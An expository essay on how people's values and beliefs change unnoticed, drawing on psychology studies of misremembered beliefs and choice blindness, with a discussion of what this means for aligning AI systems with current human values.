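# Whether changes in a person's values are predictable and go unnoticed, and what this means for aligning AI with current values

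## What it means for a value change to be predictable, and to go undetected

People's values, attitudes and beliefs change over time. An outside observer could forecast the direction of some of these changes. In some cases, the person changing does not foresee the change, does not notice it, or later denies it. Psychologists and other social scientists study such changes with surveys that follow people for years and with experiments that shift an opinion within an hour. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values, often propose that a system should serve the values people hold now. That proposal depends on how stable those values are and how well people can report them.

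Knowing who can predict a change in a person's values does little to settle in what sense the change goes undetected, and vice versa, though the two questions are easily confused. A pollster might forecast a shift that the person also expects, and a shift that nobody expected might be obvious to the person once it has happened.

### One person's view of one issue

Suppose a thirty-year-old woman named Ruth lives in a town that proposes to put cameras on its main streets. Ruth prizes her independence, and she dislikes being watched at work or by her relatives as much as in the street. Independence is one of her values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who developed the most widely used theory of values, defines them in *Basic Human Values* as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. Ruth's opposition to the cameras is an attitude, an unfavourable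 evaluation of one particular thing. She also believes that cameras do not reduce theft. A belief is a judgment that a statement is true or false, and she could hold this one without caring about cameras. She would rather the town spent the money on street lighting, which is a preference, a ranking of one option above another.

Writers use these terms differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophers class belief itself as a "propositional attitude", and Schwartz counts values as a special kind of belief, tied to emotion. The distinctions still matter, because each of the four can change without the others. Ruth might read a good study, conclude that cameras do cut theft, and still oppose them. She might drop her opposition because the town promises to erase the footage every night, even though she values independence as much as before. Or she might drop it because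 safety has come to matter more to her. An observer who sees only her vote cannot tell the last two cases apart.

Asking for her reasons helps only somewhat. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021) note in *Attitudes and Values* that supporters of wider access to abortion cite freedom and opponents cite the sanctity of life, but that people also use values to justify an attitude after the fact. The same word can also cover different things. When Hanel and other researchers asked people in Brazil, India and the UK for situations in which equality matters, some thought of treating all children alike, others of equal pay or of ending racism. Someone could therefore give "equality" the same rating for decades while changing what they count as equality, and a questionnaire would record no change.

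Much of the cleanest evidence concerns beliefs rather than values. Wyer and Albarracín (2005), in *Belief Formation Organization and Change*, note that a belief can often be expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, which makes it easy to measure before and after presenting an argument. Wolfe and Williams, for example, tested people's memory for a belief they had recently given up. Such results apply only partly to values. Values are probably harder to change, since Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, expect them to change less readily than attitudes because they are more central to a person's self-image. But a change in values might be easier to miss than a change in beliefs, because people seldom examine their values and, as Steinert (2023) reports in *Psychology and Value*, usually perceive them as stable and immutable. An experiment on beliefs can show that a certain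 kind of error occurs, but not how often it occurs with values, or even whether it is more common with values than with beliefs.

### Four ways a change can escape the person

Suppose that Ruth at fifty supports the cameras, and that security now weighs more with her than independence.

The change is *unforeseen* if Ruth at thirty did not expect it. To show this, a researcher needs a forecast Ruth made at thirty and a later measurement to compare with it. Her recollection at fifty of what she used to expect cannot replace the forecast.

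A value change is *unnoticed* if the person does not register it while it happens. Bardi and Goodwin suggest this could happen by an automatic route, in which something in the surroundings repeatedly activates a value that the person does not hold as especially important. Each activation strengthens the value's links to other ideas until it becomes central. Their example is a migrant who hears the language of the new country every day. Because the person is unaware of the process, they resist it little. On the contrasting effortful route, a challenge makes someone think about a value and perhaps revise it. This is a proposed model and does not demonstrate that lasting unnoticed change occurs. Steinert doubts that such activation produces lasting change, because priming, the brief activation of an idea, tends to raise a value's importance only temporarily.

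Being unaware of how a value influences a decision is different from being unaware that the value has changed. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, writes that the impact of values on everyday decisions is "rarely conscious", and that people become aware of their values mainly when a decision puts two of them in conflict. This concerns the influence of values a person already has, so it isn't evidence that changes go unnoticed. Ruth could be unaware of how valuing security affects what she buys and still know, when asked, that security matters more to her than it used to. Bardi and Goodwin assume that people know what their values are, which is why psychologists can measure them by asking for ratings. But Ruth could rate her present values accurately without knowing that they have changed.

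The change is *misremembered* if Ruth at fifty denies or understates it because she recalls her old view wrongly. She says, "I was never really against them," and only a record from twenty years earlier can show that she was. Recall bias is any systematic error in what people remember. The kind that matters most here is consistency bias, in which people remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were.

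Last, a change is *misattributed* when Ruth knows that she has changed but is wrong about why. For example, she credits an article on crime figures when the cause was a run of burglaries on her street. This is the hardest of the four to establish, because someone other than Ruth has to know the real cause. The most reliable way is an experiment that exposes some people to an influence at random and leaves others alone. Even then, the experimenter learns only the influence's average effect on the group, and has to infer what changed any one member.

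None of these failures implies another. Ruth may expect to grow more cautious with age, but change too gradually to notice it happening. Or she may notice the change at forty and forget by fifty that she ever thought otherwise. These failures also don't make her new view a mistake, since she may have excellent reasons for it.

### Predicting a group and predicting a person

Claims that values change predictably usually rest on group averages. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues distinguish mean-level change, a shift in a group's average, from change in how its members rank relative to one another. Everyone in a group can come to hold a value more strongly without their order changing. The average can also stay the same while every member changes, if half go up and the other half go down by the same amount.

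A forecast can be much less reliable for one person than for a group, as an invented example shows. A group of people rate the importance of security, then rate it again years later. The average rises by 0.2 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread). Individual changes follow a normal curve around that average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in the same units. A forecaster who knows only this predicts that Ruth, a member of the group, will rate security higher the second time. The forecast is right if her change is above zero, which is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 standard deviations below the average change. About 60% of a normal curve lies above that point, so about 60% of the group rise and 40% fall. The forecast for Ruth therefore has about a 60% chance of being right, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

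In statistics, this ratio of the average change to the spread of changes is called Cohen's *d_z*, which *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* describes as the measure for paired scores from the same people. The average change in a group is much easier to predict than one person's change. For a hundred people like Ruth, the spread of their average change is 0.8 / √100 = 0.08. The expected rise of 0.2 is two and a half times that, so a forecast that their average will rise is right more than 99% of the time.

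A spread of 0.8 is reasonable over a gap of years. If scores have the same standard deviation on both occasions, the spread of changes, measured in those standard deviations, is √(2(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the correlation between the first and second scores. Bardi and colleagues cite correlations for values of around .90 over a month and around .60 over two years, in samples without particular life changes. These give spreads of about 0.45 and 0.89. Some of the scatter must be measurement error, since few people revise their values in a month. But even if all the one-month scatter is error, removing it from the example raises the 60% only to about 62%.

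That is the score of a forecaster who knows the group average and nothing about Ruth. Knowing her circumstances should help, because Schwartz says people tend to adapt their values to their circumstances: those whose jobs allow freedom of choice come to give more weight to self-direction, while economic hardship raises the importance of power and security. A forecaster who knew that Ruth was about to lose her job could use that as well as her age. Across four studies that followed people over time, Bardi and colleagues found larger value changes in people who had lived through more life-changing events. But the number of events alone predicts only how much someone's values will change, not the direction.

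### Ten values in a circle

Psychologists need a model of values to describe the direction in which a person's values have changed, and most use Schwartz's. He derives ten basic values from three requirements of human existence: the biological needs of individuals, coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Nine of the ten fall into four higher-order values, and the tenth, hedonism, shares elements of two.

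| Higher-order value | Basic values and their goals |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction: thinking and acting independently. Stimulation: novelty and challenge |
| Conservation | Security: safety and stability. Conformity: restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms. Tradition: respect for inherited customs |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement: success by social standards. Power: status, and control over people and resources |
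| Self-transcendence | Benevolence: the welfare of people close to oneself. Universalism: tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism: pleasure |

The values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, have similar motives and often call for the same action. Values on opposite sides call for opposite actions, as with openness to change and conservation, or self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Ruth's independence is part of self-direction, which is opposite security. The cameras trouble her because voting either way serves one of these values and partly sacrifices the other. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations, and Hanel and colleagues give the number as more than 80 countries. The boundaries between values are partly conventional, and Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later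 divided the same circle into 19 values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*.

The circle also links values to attitudes. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people rated their values and said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Those who gave more weight to tradition and conformity agreed less, and those who gave more weight to universalism and hedonism agreed more. These correlations compare different people at one time, so they do not establish that someone who comes to value tradition less will change her mind on the issue.

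The four studies by Bardi and colleagues tracked how values change. The first measured the values of 811 high school students in Germany and neighbouring countries twice. When one value rose in importance, compatible values rose slightly and conflicting ones fell. Value change is therefore predictable in a further sense, because someone who learns that Ruth has come to value security more can guess that she values self-direction less, even if they could not have foreseen either change. Surveys also find that older people tend to give more weight to security and tradition, though a difference between old and young at one date may reflect when they were born rather than how old they are.

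Schwartz treats a person's values as an order of priorities, so a change of values is normally a change in how much weight each one gets, which can be hard to notice. Ruth at fifty still cherishes independence and will sincerely say so. But the amount of it she would give up for safety has changed, and she may find that out only when something like the cameras forces her to choose.

### Values as a target for AI

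An alignment target is what an AI system's designers intend it to serve. For an assistant that works for Ruth, it might be her instructions, her present preferences, the preferences she would have if better informed, or her welfare. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the dominant practice takes human preferences as the target and assumes that they adequately represent human values. They trace this assumption to the economic idea of revealed preference, which holds that people's choices show what they prefer and that these preferences can be expressed as a number to maximise. They object that people construct preferences from reasons and values. We can't tell from Ruth's choice of lighting over cameras whether she cares about privacy, theft or the budget, each of which would lead to different choices elsewhere.

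Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of putting preferences into a language model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Engineers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgments of which of several answers is better, and use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. The reward model serves as the reward function, the rule that assigns each outcome a number. To turn comparisons into scores, engineers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden score *r* and a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Engineers train the reward model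 to produce the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding ten points to every score would change none of these probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) therefore stresses that comparisons can identify only differences in reward, which means that a single score does not measure how much anyone values an answer.

People make comparisons at a particular time, and the comparisons used to train a system usually come from many people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that applied methods typically pool them, so the resulting scores may describe Ruth no better than a group average does. Even a reward model fitted to Ruth alone would describe her as she was when she made the comparisons. She keeps changing after that, and the system may contribute to the change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model trained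 on comparisons can alter the comparisons that engineers collect later. If the target is her current values, the designers have to decide whether "current" means when she gave her judgments, when the system acts, or when she later lives with the result. They could ask her again from time to time, or rely on her to speak up when her values have changed, which requires her to notice the change.

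## People who misremember the beliefs they used to hold

If an AI system's designers rely on Ruth to tell them when her values have changed, she has to compare her current views with her earlier ones, which she usually knows only from memory. Researchers can check such memories if they recorded the earlier views at the time. One of the clearest checks concerns the belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, which the participants had probably given little thought.

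### Two experiments on spanking

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, surveyed introductory psychology students online at the start of a semester. Among unrelated questions, the students rated the claim about spanking from 1 ("completely disbelieve") to 9 ("completely believe"). Wolfe and Williams chose spanking because they wanted a topic on which some students would change their minds, and they reasoned that most undergraduates have no children and do not know the research. They invited back only the students who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9.

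For Experiment 1, 128 students came to the laboratory seven to eleven weeks later. They were randomly assigned to read one of two texts of about 1,900 words. One defended spanking, citing gains in obedience and flaws in the studies that find harm. The other described harmful long-term outcomes and called the evidence on short-term benefits inconclusive. About half the students therefore read a case for what they already believed, and the rest read a case against it. After a short break and two tests on the text, the students rated the claim again. The experimenter took away their rating sheets and had them circle, on a new sheet, the number they had given at the start of the semester.

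Wolfe and Williams reversed the scores of the students who had believed in spanking, so a low score always means a firm belief in the student's original position, and a higher score means a weaker one.

| Group | First answer | Answer after reading | Recalled first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, agreeing text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
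| Experiment 2, agreeing text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In Experiment 1, readers of the opposing text moved by 1.79 points and misremembered their starting point by 1.35, or three quarters of the change. That fraction overstates how much of their change they lost track of, as the other group shows. Readers of the agreeing text also became less firm, by 0.42 points, although a text on their own side is very unlikely to have weakened their view. The more likely cause is that Wolfe and Williams invited only students with extreme answers. Answers to a question like this vary from day to day, so some of those students will have first answered on an unusually firm day. When they answer again, they will be milder on average, whatever they have read in between. This effect is called regression to the mean.

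Forgetting biases recall in the same direction. On a scale from 1 to 9, a student who has forgotten answering 2 can guess at most one point too low, but up to seven points too high.

Since chance decided who read which text, the agreeing group gives an estimate of the drift and forgetting that the opposing group would have shown anyway. Subtracting it leaves the part that the opposing text produced:

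- Change in belief: (4.02 − 2.23) − (2.48 − 2.06) = 1.37
- Error in recall: (3.58 − 2.23) − (2.48 − 2.06) = 0.93

The error is 0.93 / 1.37, or about 68%, of the change, so on average students remembered starting about two thirds of the way towards their new view. The figure is rough, because Wolfe and Williams give a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.94 for the change of 1.37. It is also a ratio of two group averages, so it would be the same if every student's memory was off by two thirds of the change, or if two thirds of the students reported their new view as their old one and the rest remembered perfectly.

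Experiment 2 repeated the test on 117 students after six to ten weeks. This time the students read on paper and could underline and take notes as if for an exam. The same subtraction gives a change of 1.42 and a recall error of 0.88, or 62% of the change. The group means are the safest figures to use here, because Wolfe and Williams print some identical test statistics for different comparisons. They also give 3.30 as the overall mean for both belief after reading and recalled belief. The figure for recalled belief can't be right, because the two groups' recalled means average only about 3.1.

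Wolfe and Williams tested whether the students worked backwards from their new belief, using a mediation analysis, a statistical check on whether one thing affects another by way of a third. Once they allowed for how far each student's belief had moved, which text the student had read made no further difference to recall. That fits the idea, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because belief change and recall error are both calculated by subtracting the student's first answer. If a student carelessly circled 1 when she meant 2, she will appear to have changed by a point more than she did, and to have misremembered by a point more. Slips like this make change and recall error rise together even where neither causes the other.

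Careful reading did not seem to help students remember their old beliefs. Those who were better at recognising sentences from the text, or at listing its evidence, were no more accurate.

### Earlier experiments and longer gaps

Social psychologists had found the same pattern in attitudes more than forty years earlier. In *Testing the self-perception explanation of dissonance phenomena*, Bem and McConnell (1970) had students write essays against their own position. The students' attitudes shifted towards what they had written, and they then recalled their earlier attitudes as close to the new ones. Bem held that when people have weak inner evidence of their attitudes, they partly infer them from their own behaviour, much as an onlooker would. Poor memory for the earlier attitude fitted this theory, because a student who clearly remembered opposing something would have strong inner evidence.

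Goethals and Reckman (1973), in *The perception of consistency in attitudes*, used conversation instead. They asked high school students about several social issues, including bussing, which meant transporting children to schools outside their neighbourhood for racial integration. A couple of weeks later, students who agreed about bussing met in small groups to discuss it. Each group included a confederate, who secretly worked for the experimenters and had persuasive arguments ready for the other side. The students moved towards the confederate's position, and their recollections of their first answers were closer to their new attitudes than to what they had originally said. According to the psychologist Jeremy Dean in *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, students who had favoured bussing recalled having been against it.

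Goethals and Reckman also had a control group, which took no part in the discussions and recalled its first answers correctly. Dean concludes that the errors had "nothing to do with forgetting". That doesn't follow, because a student whose attitude has stayed the same will give the right answer by reporting her present attitude, even if she has forgotten the first questionnaire entirely. The same goes for the readers of the agreeing text in the spanking experiments. In Experiment 1 their average recollection and their average present belief were both 2.48, as one would expect if they were reporting their present beliefs, so their accuracy is poor evidence that they remembered anything.

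*Stability and change in political attitudes* (Markus, 1986) used a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly. Americans who had given their political opinions in 1973 gave them again in 1982 and also recalled their earlier answers. Their recollections were closer to their 1982 opinions than to what they had said in 1973. This is nearer to Ruth's case than a laboratory experiment is, since the opinions were political and changed in ordinary life, over years rather than a few weeks. But the result is harder to interpret, because people gave their recollections and present opinions in one sitting, with the same mood and the same understanding of the scale. This alone would bring the two answers closer together, and without an equivalent of the agreeing text, it's hard to say how much of the resemblance comes from it.

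*Reconstructing memory for emotions* (Levine, 1997) studied supporters of Ross Perot, the independent candidate who abruptly left the American presidential race in July 1992 and later rejoined it. The supporters described their feelings about his withdrawal soon after it happened, and recalled those feelings after the November election. Their memories had shifted in line with how they had since come to see the event. Because the study concerns emotions rather than beliefs or values, it mainly shows that the bias isn't limited to forgettable questionnaire answers, since committed supporters presumably cared a good deal when Perot quit.

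### Working out the past from the present

*Relation of implicit theories to the construction of personal histories* (Ross, 1989) offers an explanation for these cases, including the bussing results. A person trying to recall an old attitude starts from her present one, which comes to mind easily. She then applies an implicit theory, an assumption she may never have put into words, about whether attitudes of that kind stay the same or change. If she assumes stability, she concludes that she used to think roughly what she thinks now, and her error will be about as large as any change that has occurred.

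People may also assume they have changed when they have not. Conway and Ross (1984), in *Getting what you want by revising what you had*, studied students who took a study skills course that did not raise their grades. Afterward, these students recalled their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, while students on the waiting list showed no such bias. The students expected a course to help, and they could believe they had improved by remembering their earlier skills as worse.

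A person's account of her past can understate a change or invent one. If Ruth, at fifty, thinks that sensible people don't change their minds about civil liberties, she may recall that she never much minded cameras. If she thinks that everybody grows more cautious with age, she may recall opposing them more fiercely than she did. In both cases she is reporting her theory of how people change. Recollection alone is therefore a poor guide to how much people change, which matters in studies that compare predicted, recalled and measured change.

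The weakness of Ross's account is that it fits errors in both directions. To test it, a researcher has to find out which theory someone holds before looking at what they recall. Conway and Ross came close to doing this, since people plainly expect a course to improve them. Wolfe and Williams did not measure their students' theories. Hessler, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs*, acknowledge that it is unclear why a person adopts one theory or the other.

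Wolfe and Williams lean towards a simpler explanation, in which people build their answer from whatever comes to mind most easily, without needing a theory about themselves. In September, a student may have judged spanking from a vague feeling or a memory of her own childhood. In November, she has just read 1,900 words of evidence, which affects both what she believes and what she thinks she used to believe. Wolfe and Williams note that both explanations could be true, and their data do not distinguish between them.

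### From bad recall to unawareness

Wolfe and Williams also claim, in their paper's title, that people have poor "metacognitive awareness" of belief change, meaning awareness of their own thinking. They measure that awareness by how well students recall their first answer. They prefer this to asking students directly whether a belief has changed, because a person can only judge that correctly by remembering the old belief.

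But a student can notice that her belief has changed without remembering her old answer. She might put down the text thinking "that has shaken me" and still have no idea whether she circled a 2 or a 3 ten weeks ago. Hessler and colleagues found that people recall such numbers poorly in a similar experiment, an undergraduate research project on whether television violence causes real violence. Just before the recall questions, an experimenter read the students their earlier answers on several unrelated topics, including spanking and social media, and the students confirmed them. When the students then recalled those answers, they were still off by between 0.68 and 0.90 points on average.

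The spanking data also show some signs that students were aware of the change. After reading the opposing text in Experiment 1, students rated their present belief at 4.02 and their old one at 3.58, so they reported a change of 0.44 points. Readers of the agreeing text reported none on average. Students who read the opposing text therefore reported about a third of the 1.37-point change it produced, and did not report the other 68%. It is more accurate to say that they greatly underestimated the change than that they were unaware of it.

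Wolfe and Williams concede that some students may have had no belief before the survey and made up their first answer on the spot. Such a student has given two answers, each reflecting what she thought at the time, so forgetting the first is hardly a failure to notice that she changed her mind. This doubt applies much less to someone who has held a view for years and argued for it.

In *MisInformation about Past Beliefs Influences Current Beliefs*, a talk on a later experiment from the same laboratory, Hart (2021) contrasts two explanations for misremembered beliefs, an honest error of memory and a desire to be consistent. The second draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting ideas. A student who finds that she has changed her mind might ease the discomfort by remembering her old view as closer to her new one. But she must at some level have registered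 the change to do this, as Ross and Conway pointed out in 1986. If dissonance explains the errors, they are evidence that people notice their beliefs changing.

Hessler and colleagues tested part of this by changing the order of the questions. All of their students read a text that argued against their own view of television violence. Some then stated their present belief before recalling their old one, as in the spanking experiments, and others recalled the old one first. If students were adjusting their memories to match an answer they had just given, those who recalled first should have been more accurate. But their average error was 1.98 points, compared with 1.47 for those who recalled second, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is evidence against the simplest version of the consistency explanation. Students may still have wanted to look consistent to themselves,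 since they knew what they now believed whether or not they had written it down.

In the same data, a student's present belief predicted what she recalled, while her actual first answer added nothing significant. But the design would hide any surviving trace of the old belief, because Hessler and colleagues, like Wolfe and Williams, invited back only students with extreme answers. After the researchers reversed the low scores, every student's first answer was 7, 8 or 9, and answers that vary so little can't predict much.

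Studies that asked people directly whether their views had changed give better evidence of unawareness. In Dean's account of the bussing experiment, students wrongly said that the discussion had not significantly changed their views and had, if anything, confirmed them. People also make the opposite mistake. Wolfe and Williams review experiments in which people read arguments on both sides of a controversy and then judged whether their own attitudes had changed. Participants often said that their views had hardened, but ratings taken before and after mostly did not show this. People seem to be bad at judging how their views have changed, even when they don't have to recall an earlier rating.

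The experiments give much stronger evidence that people misremember their earlier views than that they fail to notice their views changing. They still give some evidence of unnoticed change, at least for views that people hold loosely and that shift within an hour. Jarrett's (2017) article on the spanking study for the British Psychological Society, *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change*, warns that extreme or deeply held beliefs might behave differently. The study excluded anyone who answered 4, 5 or 6, so the students' answers were extreme, but the students presumably weren't deeply committed to them. Ruth's opposition to cameras rests on a value she cares about, and she has probably defended it aloud, which would give her more occasions to remember. But a change in the weight she gives to safety has no single text or conversation to mark it.

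Some evidence links awareness of having changed one's beliefs to greater openness. In the television experiment, students with larger recall errors were less interested in reading more about the topic, on either side (a correlation of −0.26), whereas the size of the change in belief did not predict interest. Denison (2019), in *Awareness of Belief Change About Gun Control Predicts Information Seeking*, let students choose actual articles to read and found that those who recalled their old beliefs more accurately were more likely to read further articles on gun control, but not on other topics. This may be because, as Wolfe and Williams had suggested, people who wrongly think their beliefs never change see little point in engaging with the other side. But the causation could easily run the other way, with people who care about a topic both reading more and remembering their old beliefs better.

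### Reminding people what they used to think

An obvious remedy is to show people a record of their earlier beliefs. Wolfe, Williams and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of doing this in *Verification of past beliefs influences current beliefs*. In their first experiment, students reported what they believed about television violence, then returned some weeks later and read a text arguing against that belief. Some of them verified their earlier answer before giving their current one. These students reported beliefs closer to their original ones than the other students did.

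Hessler and colleagues had found the same effect with a very similar design, described in their manuscript. An experimenter read each student their earlier answers, ostensibly to check that the records matched. Students who heard their old answer on television violence then reported a change of 1.72 points, compared with 2.51 and 2.73 in the two groups that did not hear it. The reminder reduced the reported change by roughly a third.

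The second experiment by Wolfe and colleagues concerned gun control and used a trick from studies that secretly swap people's answers. Some students were asked to verify their true earlier belief, some were asked to verify the opposite of what they had said, and some verified nothing about gun control. *Does Misinformation About Past Beliefs Influence Current Beliefs?* (Wolfe, Williams and colleagues, 2020), an interim report on what appears to be the same experiment, found that 91% of the students who saw their true answer confirmed it, and 80% of those who saw the opposite answer confirmed that.

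The 80% figure probably overstates how little people know about their past beliefs. About half of the students had read a text that supported their own view, so they had little reason to change it. For the total to reach 80%, about 60% of these students must have accepted the false answer, even if everyone in the other half did. On Ross's account they should have rejected it, because a person who assumes that her views are stable, and who now firmly believes in gun control, would infer that she believed in it before. Many of them probably consulted neither their memory nor their present belief. The experimenters had described the task as a routine check of records, so students may have approved the answers without thinking about them.

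Shallow acceptance would also explain why the false answers had no effect on what students later said they believed. If people build their current belief from whatever is most on their minds, as Wolfe and colleagues propose, a false record should shift that belief just as a true one does, provided they take it in. Another possible explanation is that only a true reminder can bring back the reasons a student once had. None of the experiments distinguishes between these explanations.

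The evidence that true reminders of past beliefs reduce change is weaker for gun control than for television. The interim report, on 325 students, found no significant effect of verification. *Information about Past Beliefs Influences Current Beliefs*, a later poster by Hart, Russell and colleagues on almost the same number of students, reports that true reminders led to less change than false ones or none. Since the sample had hardly changed, the results probably differ because the researchers analysed it differently. Even the television result is not overwhelming, with a *p* value of .03 in the 2014 manuscript.

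Even so, psychologists have long had reason to doubt that reminding people of their earlier view leaves their present view unaffected. Greenwald (1975) set out what two rival theories predict when people who have acted against an attitude are reminded of it. Dissonance theory predicts that they will change their attitude more, because the reminder sharpens the conflict between what they thought and what they did. Self-perception theory predicts less change, because the reminder strengthens their inner evidence about what they think. These predictions may not carry over to people who read a text rather than write an essay against their own view, and the television result can't decide between the theories.

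These experiments do not show what causes the pull, so they cannot settle whether it is a distortion. A student who hears her old answer from an experimenter sitting beside her may change her report, but not her belief, to avoid seeming fickle. Hessler and colleagues suggest that the effect might shrink if the reminder came from a computer and the answer were anonymous. But if the old answer brings back considerations that a one-sided text had pushed out of mind, the belief she reports after the reminder may be more considered than the one she would have reported without it. Beliefs reported without a reminder are not a neutral baseline either, because students report them minutes after reading a case for one side.

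An AI assistant that stored what Ruth told it at thirty would face the same difficulty. Showing her the record before asking about cameras might draw her back towards a view she had left for good reasons, but if she never saw it, she might go on believing she had always thought as she does now. The designers could have the assistant ask for her present view first, then show her the old one and ask whether she stands by the change, which would at least preserve an answer given before the reminder. If her two answers differed, the designers would still have to decide which to count as her current view.

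## People who defend a choice they did not make

The false records of students' views on gun control use a trick from research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's recorded choice or answer has been replaced by a different one. In most of this research, people have to explain the substituted choice as well as confirm it, which makes inattention a less likely reason for their acceptance. A person who accepts a false record may not have changed her mind, since she could defend the answer for a minute and then return to her earlier view.

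### Swapped photographs

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues at Lund University in Sweden published the first such experiment in 2005, with 120 participants. The experimenter held up fifteen pairs of photographs of women, one pair at a time, and the participant pointed to the woman they found more attractive. After each choice, the experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. The participant picked it up and, in some rounds, explained why they had chosen it. In three rounds, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph and used it to hand over the picture of the woman the participant had rejected.

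After two people who saw through the trick were excluded, 354 swaps remained. Participants noticed 46 of them, or 13%, as they happened. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes everyone who claimed in a later interview to have noticed, even those who also pointed to photographs that had not been swapped. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to look, but no more often when the two women looked quite different than when they looked alike.

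In about 13% of the explanations for swapped photographs, participants mentioned something that only the woman in the photograph they had been handed had. One man said he liked earrings. Such a reason cannot have guided the original choice. Psychologists call it a confabulation, a sincere explanation that a person makes up without knowing it. Another 11% of the explanations fitted only the woman originally chosen. One participant, for example, was holding a picture of a solemn woman but said she had chosen it for the smile. Most of the rest would have suited either woman, so it is impossible to tell whether they guided the original choice or were made up afterwards. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as those of real ones.

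Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom moved the task to a computer and found that participants often later remembered the swapped picture as their own choice. In one version, participants correctly remembered 92% of their choices when there had been no swap, but only 33% when they had missed a swap. If they had simply forgotten, they would have guessed right about half the time. They must have used the swapped picture as evidence of what they had chosen, much as people use their present beliefs to work out their past ones.

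### Swapped answers about morals and politics

Choosing the prettier of two strangers has few consequences. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate twelve statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). In one group, 81 people rated abstract principles, while the other 79 rated issues then in the Swedish news. One issue, similar to Ruth's cameras, was whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

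The statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper, which covered the same statements with their meaning reversed. When the participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there. The participant then turned back to find the old ratings next to the reversed statements, so someone who had wanted to forbid the monitoring now appeared to want it permitted. The experimenter asked the participant to read three of the answers aloud, two of them reversed, and explain them. To rule out misreading, the experimenter also stated the position aloud ("so you do agree that...").

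Participants noticed 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues at the time. In the interview afterwards, they claimed to have noticed a further 8% or 11% of the principles (Hall and colleagues give both figures) and hardly any more of the issues. Of all participants, 69% missed at least one of their two reversals, and 53% argued so clearly for the opposite of an original answer that three raters, who did not know the original answer, all placed them on the reversed side.

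The participants had better grounds for accepting the false answers than the word "blindness" suggests. They were looking at their own marks on their own questionnaire, and it would have been strange to suspect a forgery. Those who objected said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. So the experiment set the participants' sense of what they thought against what looked like excellent evidence of what they had said a few minutes earlier, and about half the time they went with the evidence.

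Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, went on to test 162 voters near the end of the 2010 Swedish general election campaign. Participants marked how they intended to vote on a line running from certain support for the left-wing coalition to certain support for the right-wing one, then rated twelve policies on which the coalitions disagreed. For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favoured the opposing coalition and stuck it over the first. Another 47 discussed their real answers, and the researchers excluded the remaining two because the trick failed.

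The experimenters altered an average of 6.8 answers per person and asked participants to give reasons for about four of these. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed. The experimenter then added up the answers on the form to show which coalition they favoured. Because they had corrected too few answers, 92% of participants got a total that favoured the wrong coalition, and all of them accepted it as their own. When asked again how they would vote, participants with altered forms had moved an average of 15.9 points on the 100-point line towards the false total, while the controls had moved 1.7 points towards their true one.

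Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of these voters were open to changing sides, compared with the roughly 10% whom pollsters considered undecided. That count is generous because it includes the 18% who were undecided before the experiment, a third of whom then picked a side. In all, 29% started with a side and gave it up: 19% became undecided and 10% switched sides. That is still a lot of movement so close to an election, but the participants marked their new intention minutes after seeing the total, and the experimenters then told them about the trick, so nobody knows how many would have voted differently.

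The result has not held up well in other countries, either. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* reports that a similar study in Argentina found no change in voting intentions. *Depolarizing American voters* describes a US experiment in which false answers made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, but claims only that this happened "at least momentarily".

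### How long the shifted attitudes last

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, delayed telling participants about the trick to see what happened next. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people recruited at Lund University, participants used a tablet to rate twelve policy proposals from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant. The tablet had moved two of these to the other side of the midpoint. Participants had to read each proposal aloud and say how far they agreed with it, and half also had to explain why. They could change any answer that looked wrong. Participants rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week.

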